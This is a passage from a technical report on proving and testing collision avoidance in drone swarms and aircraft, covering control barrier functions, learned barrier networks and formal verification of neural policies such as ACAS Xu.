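A successful flight on real hardware shows, as simulation cannot, that the network runs fast enough on the drone's processor, that the sensors supply usable data, and that the simulator is not so wrong that the drones crash at once. LEARN uses a tiny processor and no outside help, so all three were in serious doubt until its flights succeeded.

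These flights provide much less evidence about how often a collision will happen. A policy that fails in one flight out of three would still complete five in a row about once in eight attempts, so Choi and colleagues' five clean flights cannot rule out even that failure rate. The 36 clean flights are stronger but still limited evidence, because a policy that crashes once in 50 flights would complete 36 in a row almost half the time. Five drones in one flight also do not count as five independent tests, since they share the same weather and obstacles and are affected by one another's mistakes. A later section covers how many trials a given level of confidence requires.

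The flights also have to resemble the intended use. Chiu and colleagues warn that fast-moving obstacles, strong wind or people could make their policy fail, and Huang and colleagues trained theirs only with stationary obstacles. A laboratory team usually chooses the layout, charges the batteries and replaces damaged propellers, while an operator who flies the same drones every day will face worn motors, crowded radio channels and perhaps a group twice the size. Thirty-six two-minute flights total 72 minutes, far short of the billion flight hours in Giacomossi and colleagues' collision target.

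## Can a barrier function guarantee that robots stay apart?

A few dozen collision-free flights are weak evidence that the next thousand will be safe, so engineers would prefer a proof that covers every situation. The usual method is a control barrier function, a formula that scores how safe the robots' current state is, with a rule that limits how fast the score may fall. If the formula is right and the robots can always follow the rule, they never collide. Delayed data, weak motors or a third robot can break one of these conditions. When nobody can write the formula, researchers train a neural network to replace it, and the proof doesn't apply until someone has checked the network.

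### A score that may only fall so fast

Let x be the state of the system, meaning the positions and velocities of all the robots. The barrier function h(x) turns that state into a single number. Designers choose h so that it is negative in every state where two robots are too close, and the states with h(x) ≥ 0 make up the safe set. The robots must then choose actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which the score changes and α is a positive number that the designer picks. With α = 1 per second, a score of 2 may fall by at most 2 per second and a score of 0.5 by at most 0.5 per second. A score of 0 may not fall at all.

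If a score starts at h₀ and satisfies the rule, it is at least h₀e^(−αt) after t seconds. This lower bound shrinks towards zero but never becomes negative, so a system that starts in the safe set stays there. A larger α lets robots approach the edge of the set faster and brake later.

Computers choose actions in steps, so designers often use a discrete-time version, in which the score at the next step must be at least (1 − λ) times the current score. With λ = 0.1, the score keeps at least 90% of its value at every step. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Model-Guided Distributed MPC for UAV Swarm Formation Flying Under Switching Directed Graphs*, used this rule with a hand-written formula to keep three real drones away from obstacles in wind, without GPS or motion capture. Their software estimates the wind's force and counteracts it. The barrier includes an extra margin for the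 estimation error, which they assume stays below a known limit.

### Changing an action as little as possible

A barrier can make any policy safer through a safety filter, which is software that sits between the policy and the motors. Suppose a robot drives towards a wall, must stay at least 0.5 m from it, and can set its speed v directly. If d is the distance to the wall, then h = d − 0.5 and dh/dt = −v, so the rule becomes v ≤ α(d − 0.5). With α = 1, the robot may drive at up to 2 m/s when it is 2.5 m from the wall. At that distance, the filter passes a 1 m/s command from the policy unchanged but reduces a 3 m/s command to 2 m/s, the nearest permitted speed.

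With more robots and more directions of motion, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every control step. It minimises ‖u − u_policy‖², the squared difference between its action u and the policy's action, subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh and the limits of the motors. For most robots dh/dt depends linearly on the action, so this is a quadratic program, which standard solvers handle quickly. The proof depends on the formula, the model of the robot's motion and the solver, but not on the policy, which may be a network that nobody understands.

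In a group, each pair of robots adds a condition that involves both robots' actions. A central computer can solve for all the robots' actions together, or each robot can make half the change its pair needs. Zhang and colleagues, who developed GCBF+, tried both approaches in simulation with hand-written barriers. The central version exceeded their computing limits beyond 32 robots. The shared version's results depended heavily on α. With α at 0.1, the robots were about as safe as under the learned GCBF+ method, but many never reached their goals. At 1.0, they braked so late that their motors hit their limits, and more robots collided.

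### Two drones head-on

A barrier based on distance alone fails for drones because a drone cannot change its speed instantly, so the formula also has to include braking. Under h = d − 0.5, where d is the distance in metres, two drones 1 m apart and closing at 6 m/s would get a safe score of +0.5, although they can no longer brake in time.

Wang, Ames and Egerstedt published one in 2017, which Zhang and colleagues reproduce. For two drones that can each brake at a, must stay a distance s apart, and approach each other at closing speed c, it is

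h = √(2 · 2a · (d − s)) − c

The square root is the highest closing speed at which the two drones can still stop in the distance they have left if both brake fully. The barrier value is that speed minus their current closing speed.

Suppose each drone flies at 3 m/s and can brake at 3 m/s², and the separation distance is 0.5 m. The closing speed is 6 m/s and the combined braking is 6 m/s². At a gap of 4 m,

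h = √(2 · 6 · (4 − 0.5)) − 6 ≈ +0.48

so the state is safe. It is also close to the edge. With α = 1, a filter would make each drone brake at about 2.5 m/s² straight away, out of the 3 m/s² available.

Now suppose the position data are 0.1 seconds old. The drones have flown 0.6 m closer in the meantime, so the true gap is 3.4 m and

h = √(2 · 6 · (3.4 − 0.5)) − 6 ≈ −0.10

The filter still uses the old gap and computes +0.48. Even if both drones brake fully now, they need 3 m to stop and end up 0.4 m apart. Drones the size of a Crazyflie would breach the separation distance but not crash. With the 0.2-second delay in neighbour data that Choi and colleagues simulated, the true gap would be only 2.8 m, and the drones would hit each other unless they swerved.

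The designer can allow for delay by increasing s by the distance the drones may cover in that time. A delay of 0.1 seconds at 6 m/s adds 0.6 m, which raises the smallest safe gap at this speed from 3.5 m to 4.1 m. The proof then holds for delays up to 0.1 seconds. The delay has no fixed limit if the radio can drop several messages in a row, so the designer also has to decide what a drone does when its data are too old.

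### When no action is permitted

The head-on formula assumes that both drones brake for each other, but a third drone can make that impossible. In the first section's corridor example, suppose the middle drone hovers while a neighbour approaches from each side at 3 m/s. At a gap of 1.25 m on each side, the formula gives 0 for both pairs, so both count as safe. The middle drone cannot retreat from both neighbours at once. If it stays put, each neighbour needs 1.5 m to stop but has only 0.75 m before it breaches the separation distance.

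In this state the quadratic program has no solution, even though each pair of robots passed its own test. The proof is sound, but it assumes that every safe state has a permitted action, and a formula written for pairs does not ensure this for three robots.

Wang, Ames and Egerstedt added a fallback that makes a drone brake as hard as it can when its filter finds no solution. Zhang and colleagues tested this in simulation, and close to 100% of the robots avoided collisions. They suspect that the remaining collisions came from the simulator's time steps, because the 2017 proof assumes that the controller reacts continuously. With the fallback, however, many robots spent their time braking and did not arrive. A later section covers handing control to a simpler backup as a method in its own right.

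### Training a network to be the barrier

The head-on formula works because its drones move simply and have one obvious way to avoid a collision. A realistic quadrotor model has 12 state variables and four limited motors, and the obstacles may be known only as points from a laser scanner. Zhang and colleagues note that there is no systematic way to write a barrier for groups of robots with limited motors. They therefore train one network to compute the barrier function h and a second to act as the policy.

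Training begins by labeling states. A state can be unsafe before any collision, because the drones may already be going too fast to stop. So for most of their robot models, the team runs the current policy forward for 32 steps, or about one second. If a robot stays clear of everything throughout, its starting state is labeled "safe". A state with a collision in it is labeled "unsafe", and the rest get no label. The safety rate dropped with only 4 steps of lookahead, or about an eighth of a second. The head-on example would suggest this result, because those drones take a full second to stop.

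The barrier network then learns by reducing the sum of three penalties:

- For each state labelled safe, max(0, 0.02 − h), which pushes the score above zero.
- For each state labelled unsafe, max(0, 0.02 + h), which pushes it below zero.
- For every sampled state, 0.2 × max(0, 0.02 − dh/dt − αh), which pushes the network towards obeying the barrier rule. The software estimates dh/dt from the change in h over one time step.

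The margin of 0.02 gives the network some slack in states close to the sampled ones. If all three penalties reach zero, the network meets the conditions on every sample, but this does not prove that it meets them in the states between samples.

At each training step, a safety filter corrects the action of a simple goal-seeking controller, and the policy network learns to imitate the corrected action. The filter is a quadratic program that uses the current barrier network. This was the main change from the group's earlier method, *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023), in which the policy imitated the uncorrected controller. Because that controller ignores other robots, one part of the loss rewarded actions that another part penalised. *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions* reports that in crowded simulations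 with 512 drones, 32% avoided all collisions under the earlier method and 78% under GCBF+.

The filter is used only during training because it needs every robot's action at once, which would require a central computer. As with LEARN, nothing overrides the policy in flight.

### One barrier for any number of robots

The G in GCBF+ stands for "graph". Each robot uses the same network to compute its own score from the robots and obstacles within its sensing radius. An attention layer gives each neighbour a weight that should fall smoothly to zero at the edge of that radius. Otherwise, the score could jump when a neighbour comes into range, which would invalidate the argument that h can fall only gradually.

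Zhang and colleagues prove that if such a function satisfies the barrier rule for every robot in every arrangement, it keeps a fleet of any size safe. Earlier results covered only one fixed number of robots. The proof does not show that a trained network meets the theorem's conditions. In the team's tests, the attention weights did approach zero at the sensing radius, but nothing in the training forced them to. The rule also involves the neighbours' actions, so the argument assumes that every neighbour runs the same policy and does not cover a visiting drone from another operator.

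In tests with 128 obstacles, more than 98% of the robots reached their goals without a collision, even in groups of 1,024, although the policy had trained with only 8 robots and 8 obstacles. The paper's overall figure for groups of more than 1,000 is lower, with over 80% of robots avoiding collisions, so nearly 200 robots in a group of 1,000 could still collide. Crowding probably explains most of the difference. In the two-dimensional tests with obstacles, 1,024 robots shared an area 32 units wide. The tests without obstacles put the same number in an area as small as 8 units wide, making them up to 16 times as dense.

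Six real Crazyflies then swapped places across a circle 32 times, and 8 more times around large obstacles, without a collision. In other flights, the drones landed on moving ground robots and avoided an obstacle that a person moved at random. A laptop ran the policy 50 times a second, and base stations in the room supplied the positions. The drones carried no laser, so the software simulated the laser readings. The flights are good evidence that the policy works with real motors and air, but they do not test it with onboard sensing.

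Zhang and colleagues do not claim a guarantee for the trained networks. They write that formally verifying that the policy is always safe would be difficult, if not impossible.

### Building symmetry into the barrier

A learned barrier can be made more accurate by reducing what it has to learn. If a scene of drones and obstacles turns about the vertical axis or shifts sideways, the danger stays the same and the right action turns with the scene. An ordinary network has to learn this from examples in every direction. *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions* describes networks with this symmetry built in. Each robot's network first converts its surroundings into the robot's own frame of reference, so it receives the same input for every rotated version of a scene.

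With 8 or 16 simulated drones, this method and GCBF+ both prevented all collisions. With 512 drones and no obstacles, about 90% of drones avoided all collisions under this method, with an average of 0.5 collisions per drone, compared with 78% and 1.5 under GCBF+. Symmetry lets the network apply what it learns from one scene to many similar ones, but if it wrongly scores one arrangement as safe, it also wrongly scores every rotated version as safe.

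### Checking the trained barrier

A more direct remedy is to search the trained network for errors. *Learning Verified Safe Neural Network Controllers for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2025), by Zhang, Li and colleagues, a separate group from the GCBF+ team, builds this search into a method called VSMANC. The method trains a barrier and a policy together, with penalties much like those above and an additional reward for heading towards the goal. Marabou, a program that can prove statements about small neural networks, then checks the barrier. If it finds a state where the barrier is wrong, the method adds that state to the training data, trains again and repeats the search.

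In simulations with 32 drones on a map of random obstacles, the retraining raised the safety rate from 90% to 99%. After five rounds with the most effective setting, the safety rate reached 99.8%, compared with 96.8% after five rounds with randomly found errors.

The paper calls the result a "verified safety guarantee", which is more than the check supports, for three reasons.

Marabou could not handle the original barrier network, so the team trained a smaller network to copy it and checked the copy. The team compared which of 100 random states each network treated as violating the safety constraints. The best copy had an F1 score of 0.69, where 1 would mean full agreement. A proof about the copy therefore does not carry over to the original.

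Marabou also checked only the sign of the barrier function h, testing whether it is non-negative in starting states and safe states and negative in dangerous ones. It did not check dh/dt ≥ −αh, the condition that keeps robots inside the safe set. A formula as simple as "distance minus the required gap" would pass all three sign tests but could still rate two drones as safe when they are approaching each other fast.

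The third problem is that VSMANC defines the barrier on positions alone, although its simulated drones control their acceleration. At a given distance, the barrier has the same value whether two drones are flying apart or about to collide. A fixed safety buffer partly makes up for this, provided the drones stay below the speed the buffer was designed for.

Zhang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that the copying step makes their method less rigorous and may weaken the guarantee. In their final test, a simulation of ten drones in an outdoor scene, their method had no collisions in 20 trials, while the other methods had collisions in 10% to 55% of theirs.

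### A proof that the network does not inherit

*A Temporal Barrier Framework for Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (Barthel Sorensen, Black and colleagues, 2026) is unusually clear about where a proof stops applying. Its barrier measures time instead of distance. For each pair of aircraft, τ is the time the second would need to reach the first if it chased as hard as its speed and acceleration limits allow while the first flew straight on. The barrier function is h = τ − τ_c, where τ_c is the minimum time, in seconds, that the designer requires. As a result, h can be high for two aircraft that are close together but flying apart, and low for two distant aircraft on a collision course.

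The team proves that, with the exact barrier, an aircraft that always satisfies the rule stays safe against any pursuer and any disturbance within stated limits. Using the barrier in flight takes two steps, and each weakens this guarantee.

Calculating the exact τ means solving a hard optimisation problem for every pair at every moment. The team therefore assumes one pursuit strategy and calculates the arrival time for it. The proof covers only pursuers that use this strategy, and one with a better strategy could arrive sooner.

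Even this simpler time takes too long to compute in flight, so a neural network estimates it. The network was trained on three-quarters of 10 million examples, and its average error was under 1.5 seconds for times below 30 seconds. It can overestimate or underestimate the time. If the rule requires 10 seconds, the true time is 9 seconds and the network estimates 10.5, the filter computes a score of +0.5 and allows a state that the proof forbids. Barthel Sorensen and colleagues state that the guarantee does not transfer to the barrier that the aircraft use.

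The team proposes training the network never to overestimate the time. Then, whenever the network's output is at least 10 seconds, the true time is also at least 10 seconds, and the proof applies again for the assumed way of chasing. The aircraft would keep somewhat further apart than necessary. The team has not tested this, and training alone would not be enough. A penalty on overestimates works on the training examples, but the proof requires that the network not overestimate in any state the aircraft can reach, so somebody would still have to verify the network or bound its error.

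The table gives collisions per 100 seconds, measured in simulations of 50,000 seconds with eight aircraft. In some runs, three pursuers tried to hit them. The comparison method uses an exact formula based on distance, with no network.

| Simulated case | No barrier | Exact distance barrier | Learned time barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate routes, no pursuers | 0.170 | 0.034 | 0.012 |
| Separate routes, slower pursuers | 5.10 | 0.240 | 0.100 |
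| Separate routes, faster pursuers | 6.69 | 5.08 | 2.54 |
| Formation, slower pursuers | not reported | 0 | 0.028 |
| Formation, faster pursuers | not reported | 5.14 | 4.67 |

Without pursuers, the collision rates work out to 6 collisions in the whole run with the learned barrier and 17 with the exact one. The learned barrier was also much less cautious, and its aircraft reached nearly three times as many waypoints. Six collisions among eight aircraft in 50,000 seconds is still about one for every 19 flight hours, far more than Giacomossi and colleagues allow their search swarm. However, the simulation is harsher than ordinary traffic because it sends fast aircraft back and forth through one small sphere and counts any approach within 200 m as a collision.

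The exact barrier had 17 collisions and the learned one had six, even though the exact barrier's formula contained no approximation by a network. Barthel Sorensen and colleagues attribute the exact barrier's failures to moments when the filter had no permitted action. In this test, limited control did more harm than the network's errors. Making a learned barrier more accurate would not fix that problem, and the team leaves open how large τ_c must be for a permitted action always to exist.

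### Safe and stuck

A barrier function guarantees safety but not liveness, meaning that the robots eventually make progress. A deadlocked fleet can therefore still obey the barrier rule, and a safety filter can even cause the deadlock.

The filter can leave a robot stuck when its goal lies directly behind a wide wall. The goal-seeking controller commands the robot to drive straight ahead. Near the wall, the filter removes the forward motion, and since the controller commanded no sideways motion, the robot stops. The same thing happens at every later step, so the robot never reaches its goal. Two robots that meet head-on in a corridor can block each other in the same way. A detour would require a large departure from the commanded action now for the sake of progress later, but the filter minimizes only the change at the current step.

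The learned versions inherit this from the filter they imitate. As Zhang and colleagues added more robots to the same space, a smaller share of the GCBF+ robots reached their goals. With InforMARL, a reinforcement-learning method, nearly all robots still reached their goals, but many more collided. InforMARL's reward included a bonus for reaching the goal, which encouraged robots to push through a blockage at the expense of safety.

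*Safe Multi-Agent Navigation via Constrained HJB-Informed Learning* (Wang, Shu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed goal-seeking controller with one that looks further ahead. A third network, the value function V, learns to estimate the total cost of the rest of the journey, counting distance from the goal and control effort. The Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman (HJB) equation, a standard result in optimal control, links this cost to the best action. The resulting action has two parts. One moves the robot in the direction that lowers V, and the other, multiplied by a number λ, moves it in the direction that raises the barrier score. λ is zero if the first part already obeys the barrier rule, and otherwise just large enough to satisfy it. The policy network learns to imitate this combination.

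In simulations of four robots in three cluttered layouts, GCBF+ left one robot stuck in two layouts and drove one into an obstacle in the third. The new method brought every robot to its goal in all three. The team picked these layouts as illustrations, but the method also did better in random tests with 256 and 1,024 robots, and its lead grew with the number of obstacles. In real flights, up to eight Crazyflies swapped places around a long wall and among obstacles with inward corners, where a robot can easily get trapped. They also avoided a large moving obstacle, although the policy had been trained only with stationary ones. No drone collided or got stuck in the flights the paper describes. As with GCBF+, a computer on the ground ran the policy.

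Wang, Shu and colleagues also prove that the ideal version of their controller keeps every robot safe and brings it to its goal. The proof assumes a valid barrier, which training supplies only approximately. It also assumes a value function that depends only on the robot's offset from its goal. That is hard to reconcile with a cluttered room, where the value for a goal 2 m away also depends on whether a wall stands in between. The simulations and flights therefore support the claim of fewer deadlocks better than the theorem does. Zhang and colleagues are looking for a solution outside the barrier, in a higher-level planner that would detect a blockage and reroute one of the robots.

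## What can formal verification prove about a neural collision-avoidance policy?

For most of the learned barriers in the last section, nobody had shown that the trained network is right in every state the robots can reach. Formal verification tries to show this with software that proves a statement for every input in a stated range, including those no test will try. Such tools can handle networks of a few hundred neurons. Researchers have used them most on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. They proved that its prototype networks have many sensible properties, but later found that the same networks can steer an aircraft into a collision. For groups of robots, existing proofs cover either small networks and simple motion or the coordination rules around the policy.

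### Three different claims

"The policy is verified" can mean at least three things:

- An open-loop property describes a single run of the network, such as "if an obstacle is less than 1 m ahead, the policy commands full braking". Proving it takes only the network's weights.
- A closed-loop property describes what happens over time, such as "a drone that starts 5 m from an obstacle never comes within 0.5 m of it". The proof also needs a model of how the drone moves, because each action changes the next input.
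- A multi-agent property describes several of these loops at once, such as "no two of these ten drones ever come within 0.5 m of each other". Every drone's action now changes the other drones' inputs as well.

An open-loop property can hold while the closed-loop one fails. A drone flying at 3 m/s that can brake at 3 m/s² needs 1.5 m to stop. If its policy always starts braking 1 m from an obstacle, the drone satisfies the braking property but still hits the obstacle. The sign check in VSMANC was also open-loop.

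### Passing an interval through a network by hand

Most verification tools handle networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes a positive number through unchanged and turns a negative number into 0. Consider a network with one input x, the sideways position of an obstacle in metres, where negative means left and positive means right. It has two hidden neurons, a and b, and its output is a speed in m/s:

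a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(−x), speed = a + b

The further the obstacle is to one side, the faster the drone flies. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the speed stays below 1.5 m/s whenever x is between −1 and 1. The simplest method passes the whole interval through the network, one layer at a time:

1. If x lies in [−1, 1], then −x also lies in [−1, 1].
2. The ReLUs cut off the negative half, so a lies in [0, 1] and b lies in [0, 1].
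3. The sum therefore lies in [0, 2].

The upper bound of 2 is above 1.5, so this calculation proves nothing, but it doesn't reveal a fault either. The true speed never exceeds 1 because a and b cannot both be positive, but step 3 treats them as if they could vary independently. In a network with many layers, this kind of slack builds up.

Splitting the problem into cases removes the slack. If x is between 0 and 1, then b is 0 and the speed lies in [0, 1]. If x is between −1 and 0, then a is 0 and the speed again lies in [0, 1]. The two cases cover every input, which proves that the speed never exceeds 1 m/s.

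Each split fixes whether a neuron is on or off. Once every neuron is fixed, the network is a linear formula that standard solvers handle exactly. But the number of cases can double with each neuron, so a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on all of them.

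Their tool, also called Reluplex, avoids most of the splits. It combines the network's equations with the opposite of the desired property and searches for an input that satisfies both. Any such input is a counterexample, and if the tool shows that none exists, the property holds. During the search, a ReLU's input and output may temporarily be inconsistent. The tool repairs these mismatches one at a time and splits a neuron into cases only after five repairs. After splitting about a tenth of the neurons, it could often settle all the others from the bounds.

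### What Reluplex proved about ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu began as a table of more than 2 GB that gives the best advice for each encounter between two aircraft. Because of concern that the table was too large for certified aircraft computers, researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce it in less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLUs, and its inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and both aircraft's speeds. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", which requires no manoeuvre, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network runs.

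Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks. The table gives six of them, with the total computing time for each.

| Property | Networks tested | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder directly ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved for all | 8 |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5 |
| Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 |
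| Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" never scores worst | 36 | proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | no answer | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | false | 11 |

The last result revealed a real discrepancy between a network and the table. Simulations had also shown it, and the developers planned to fix it by retraining. The proofs have a small weakness because Reluplex calculates with rounded numbers. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their checks on rounding errors increase confidence in the answers but do not guarantee them.

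All ten properties are open-loop, so proving them does not prove that the aircraft will avoid a collision, as Bak and Tran (2022) explain in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. A proof that the network commands a turn does not show that the aircraft turns far enough in time, and the network may issue a different advisory a second later. A network that alternated between "strong left" and "strong right" would never advise "clear of conflict", but it would fly the aircraft almost straight at the intruder.

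### Following the aircraft forwards

A closed-loop proof has to follow the aircraft through many decisions. The direct way is to calculate the reachable set, meaning all the states that the system can get to from a given set of starting states. A team at the University of Illinois, Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues, in *Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers*, did this for two ACAS Xu encounters by combining two tools:

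1. The starting set places the aircraft anywhere on a line 2,000 ft long.
2. A network verifier called nnenum finds every advisory that the network could give from somewhere in that set.
3. A second tool, Verse, moves the whole set forward by one second under each of those advisories.
4. The tools repeat steps 2 and 3 for each new set, for about 100 seconds of flight.

The result is a branching set of tubes that should contain every path the aircraft can take. In one encounter, the intruder flew at 579 ft/s and no tube touched its path, so the team judged the network's decisions safe. In the other, the intruder flew at 1,147 ft/s and about half the tubes crossed its path. A crossing is a warning, not a confirmed collision, because a tube also contains positions the aircraft never reaches.

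The study includes the motion that Reluplex left out, but it covers only two encounters, both with an intruder that never reacts. Verse estimates from simulations how far apart nearby flight paths can drift. The guarantee for that estimate is statistical, so the final result is not a strict proof.

### Working backwards from every collision

Bak and Tran wanted to cover all encounters, so they worked backwards from the collisions. They also changed the system slightly, by rounding the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the network receives them. This leaves a finite number of possible inputs, so the software can run the network on each one, and the size or type of network no longer matters.

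The analysis divided all possible collisions into about 1.27 million cells, counting as a collision any horizontal distance under 500 ft with no vertical separation. For each cell, the software calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and kept only the positions from which the network gives the advisory that leads to the cell. It repeated this step, going back one second at a time. If no earlier positions remained, the collision could not happen. If the steps led back to aircraft more than 60,760 ft apart, the distance at which ACAS Xu first becomes active, the software had found an encounter that ends in a collision.

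It found one in less than a minute, and replaying the encounter on the original networks, without rounding, also produced a collision. This happened under generous assumptions, with perfect sensors, aircraft that follow advisories instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the way of a faster intruder behind it when the networks turned it back into the intruder's path. In another, the advisory switched from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the collision, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −180° to +180°. Both values describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

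The method also proved, in 32 minutes, that no collision was possible in the rounded system when the protected aircraft's speed was limited to 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. The proof does not cover the original networks, so an operator who wanted to rely on it would have to fly the rounded version. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second, and two aircraft closing at 2,400 ft/s can cross the danger zone in less than half a second. Bak and Tran say that known methods could extend the analysis to the times between checks.

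Random simulation was much worse at finding these failures. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million encounters, the number used in earlier testing of ACAS Xu. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained about 17 collisions on average. When the altitudes also changed, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none. The simulations found no collision in which the protected aircraft flew faster than 452 ft/s, while the backward search found one at 964 ft/s.

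### Checking only the decisions that matter

In *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues (2021) at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) reduced the work in another way. APL had already built a verified backup controller, but a backup and a learned controller can interfere with each other and keep the aircraft from making progress, so the team wanted a guarantee for the network itself. Checking its output for every input was too difficult, so they looked for the inputs where its choice makes a difference.

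In many states, any action is safe for the next step because the other aircraft is too far away. In others, no action can guarantee safety. Only the states in between, which the team calls critical, require the right decision now. If the network makes a safe choice in every critical state, it avoids all collisions.

In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues tested the idea on their own small network, trained by reinforcement learning, rather than on ACAS Xu. In their simulation, two aircraft fly towards each other and control only their vertical acceleration. The intruder tries to hit the protected aircraft, which can accelerate slightly harder. They divided the possible situations into 23.2 million cells, of which 185,000, or 0.8%, were critical.

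The tool proved the network safe in 21,400 of the critical cells, about 12%. In more than 90% of the others, it found an input where the network made an unsafe choice. Fewer than 10% of randomly sampled encounters entered a critical cell, so a network can do well in ordinary simulation and still make unsafe choices in most of the cells where its decision matters. An unsafe choice does not always lead to a collision, because the proof assumes the intruder makes the worst possible moves, and a real one may not.

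### Proofs without a time limit

The Illinois method proves safety only for a chosen number of seconds. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) removes this time limit by separating the proof about motion from the proof about the network. The method starts with a set of permitted actions for each state and a proof that any controller that always picks a permitted action stays safe forever. It then has to verify only one open-loop property, that the network always picks a permitted action. A barrier function with a complete proof would play the same role as the permitted actions and their safety proof.

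Researchers applied a formal verification tool to networks inspired by ACAS X that advise a pilot to climb or descend. There is one network for each previous advisory, and each has 270 ReLUs. The tool examined eight of these networks for intruders in level flight. It proved two safe, in about 20 minutes each, and found the other six unsafe. In one case, after an advisory to climb, the network reversed to a descent, and the aircraft came dangerously close six seconds later. The tool also mapped between 5,259 and 49,428 unsafe regions for each unsafe network. Developers could use these regions for retraining.

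Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, proved that other networks in this family, for horizontal and for vertical manoeuvres, are safe as long as the aircraft's motion stays within set bounds. When they relaxed the bounds, they found potentially unsafe encounters. Bak and Tran's method took 61 seconds to prove the rounded ACAS Xu networks safe when both aircraft kept to fixed speeds of about 200 ft/s. Whether the networks are safe therefore depends heavily on the operational design domain that the proof assumes.

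### From one intruder to ten robots

In most of these studies, the other aircraft flies a simple path, but in a swarm it also runs a learned policy. *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* (Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett, 2024) introduced ReBAR, a method for this case.

They calculate backwards because forward methods can report collisions that would never happen. Suppose a robot passes an obstacle on the left in some cases and on the right in others. Forward methods often enclose all its possible positions in a single convex shape. A convex shape that contains both routes also contains the obstacle between them, so the method reports a possible collision even if the policy always avoids the obstacle. A backward method starts at the collision and looks for the states that could lead to it.

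For two robots, ReBAR works as follows:

1. It describes the pair by the position of robot 2 relative to robot 1. In the experiments, a collision is any relative position inside a square that extends 1 unit in each direction.
2. It looks for all the relative positions from which the two policies would move the pair into that square at the next step.
3. A solver finds how far this dangerous region extends in several directions. Each search is a linear problem with an extra yes-or-no variable for every ReLU that could be either on or off.
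4. The limits in all these directions form a polygon that encloses the whole dangerous region, usually with some safe positions included.
5. If the polygon lies inside the collision square, the robots can only collide at the next step if they are colliding already. Robots that start apart then stay apart forever.
6. If the polygon extends beyond the square, it becomes an alarm. During operation, a quick calculation checks whether the robots' possible positions overlap it.

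Dong and colleagues trained two networks on a million examples from a hand-designed avoidance method. The networks copied the method accurately, with an average squared error of 0.001, but ReBAR could not prove the pair safe. The polygon extended outside the square on one side, where the robots' routes to their goals cross, and simulations confirmed that robots can collide from there. The calculation took 11 seconds and the alarm check took 1.4 milliseconds. The alarm gives a guarantee for the next step and can cover later steps with more polygons. The team calculated five. The alarm needs an estimate of both robots' positions, and it doesn't choose the robots' actions.

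For larger groups, the method checks each pair of robots separately. It still accounts for the third robot that caused trouble for pairwise barriers, because each policy takes the states of all the robots as input and the calculation for one pair allows the others to be anywhere. If every pair passes, the whole group is safe. The result is conservative because the calculation includes arrangements that may never occur.

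The largest test had ten robots, each with a network of 40 hidden neurons. Checking a pair took 200 to 322 seconds. Checking all 45 pairs would take up to four hours one after another, or a few minutes in parallel on enough computers. At the same rate, the 4,950 pairs among 100 robots would take about 18 days on one computer, before allowing for the larger networks that 100 robots would need. In the ten-robot test, the alarm also flagged the unsafe positions that random sampling had found. However, Dong and colleagues had not trained those robots to avoid one another, so the test doesn't show that the method can prove a group of ten safe.

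The method's assumptions exclude most of the policies in this report. The robots' motion must follow linear equations, and a tilting quadrotor's motion does not. The error in each position measurement must have a known limit. Every network takes a fixed number of robots as input, and the two avoidance networks were each trained for a single goal. Almost every decentralised swarm uses policies that observe only part of the group, which Dong and colleagues leave to future work.

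### How large a network can the tools handle?

The size of network that can be verified depends on how much of the input space the property covers. Some tools can check networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, but only for tiny changes to one input. They can check, for example, whether a small sensor error could alter the advisory. For properties that cover the whole input space, Teuber and colleagues described their 2024 result, with 270 ReLUs, as being at the frontier. Comparable proofs without a time limit had reached about 30.

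Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, review the work on aircraft collision avoidance and report that no existing tool is both complete and scalable. A complete tool always returns a definite yes or no if it has enough time. Faster tools sometimes return "don't know", as the interval calculation did in the hand-worked example. But Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, expect verification to become effective for real applications soon.

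A limit of a few hundred neurons is less restrictive for small robots, because the policies that run on a Crazyflie are also small. The harder problem for swarms is that a proof must also include the drone's motion, delayed messages and many neighbours, each of which adds dimensions to the space that the tool must search.

### Proving the coordination and testing the vehicles

If the whole system is too large to verify, engineers can divide it. Hsieh (2023), in *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, develops compositional proofs, which combine separate results about the parts. For a group of robots, the division has two steps:

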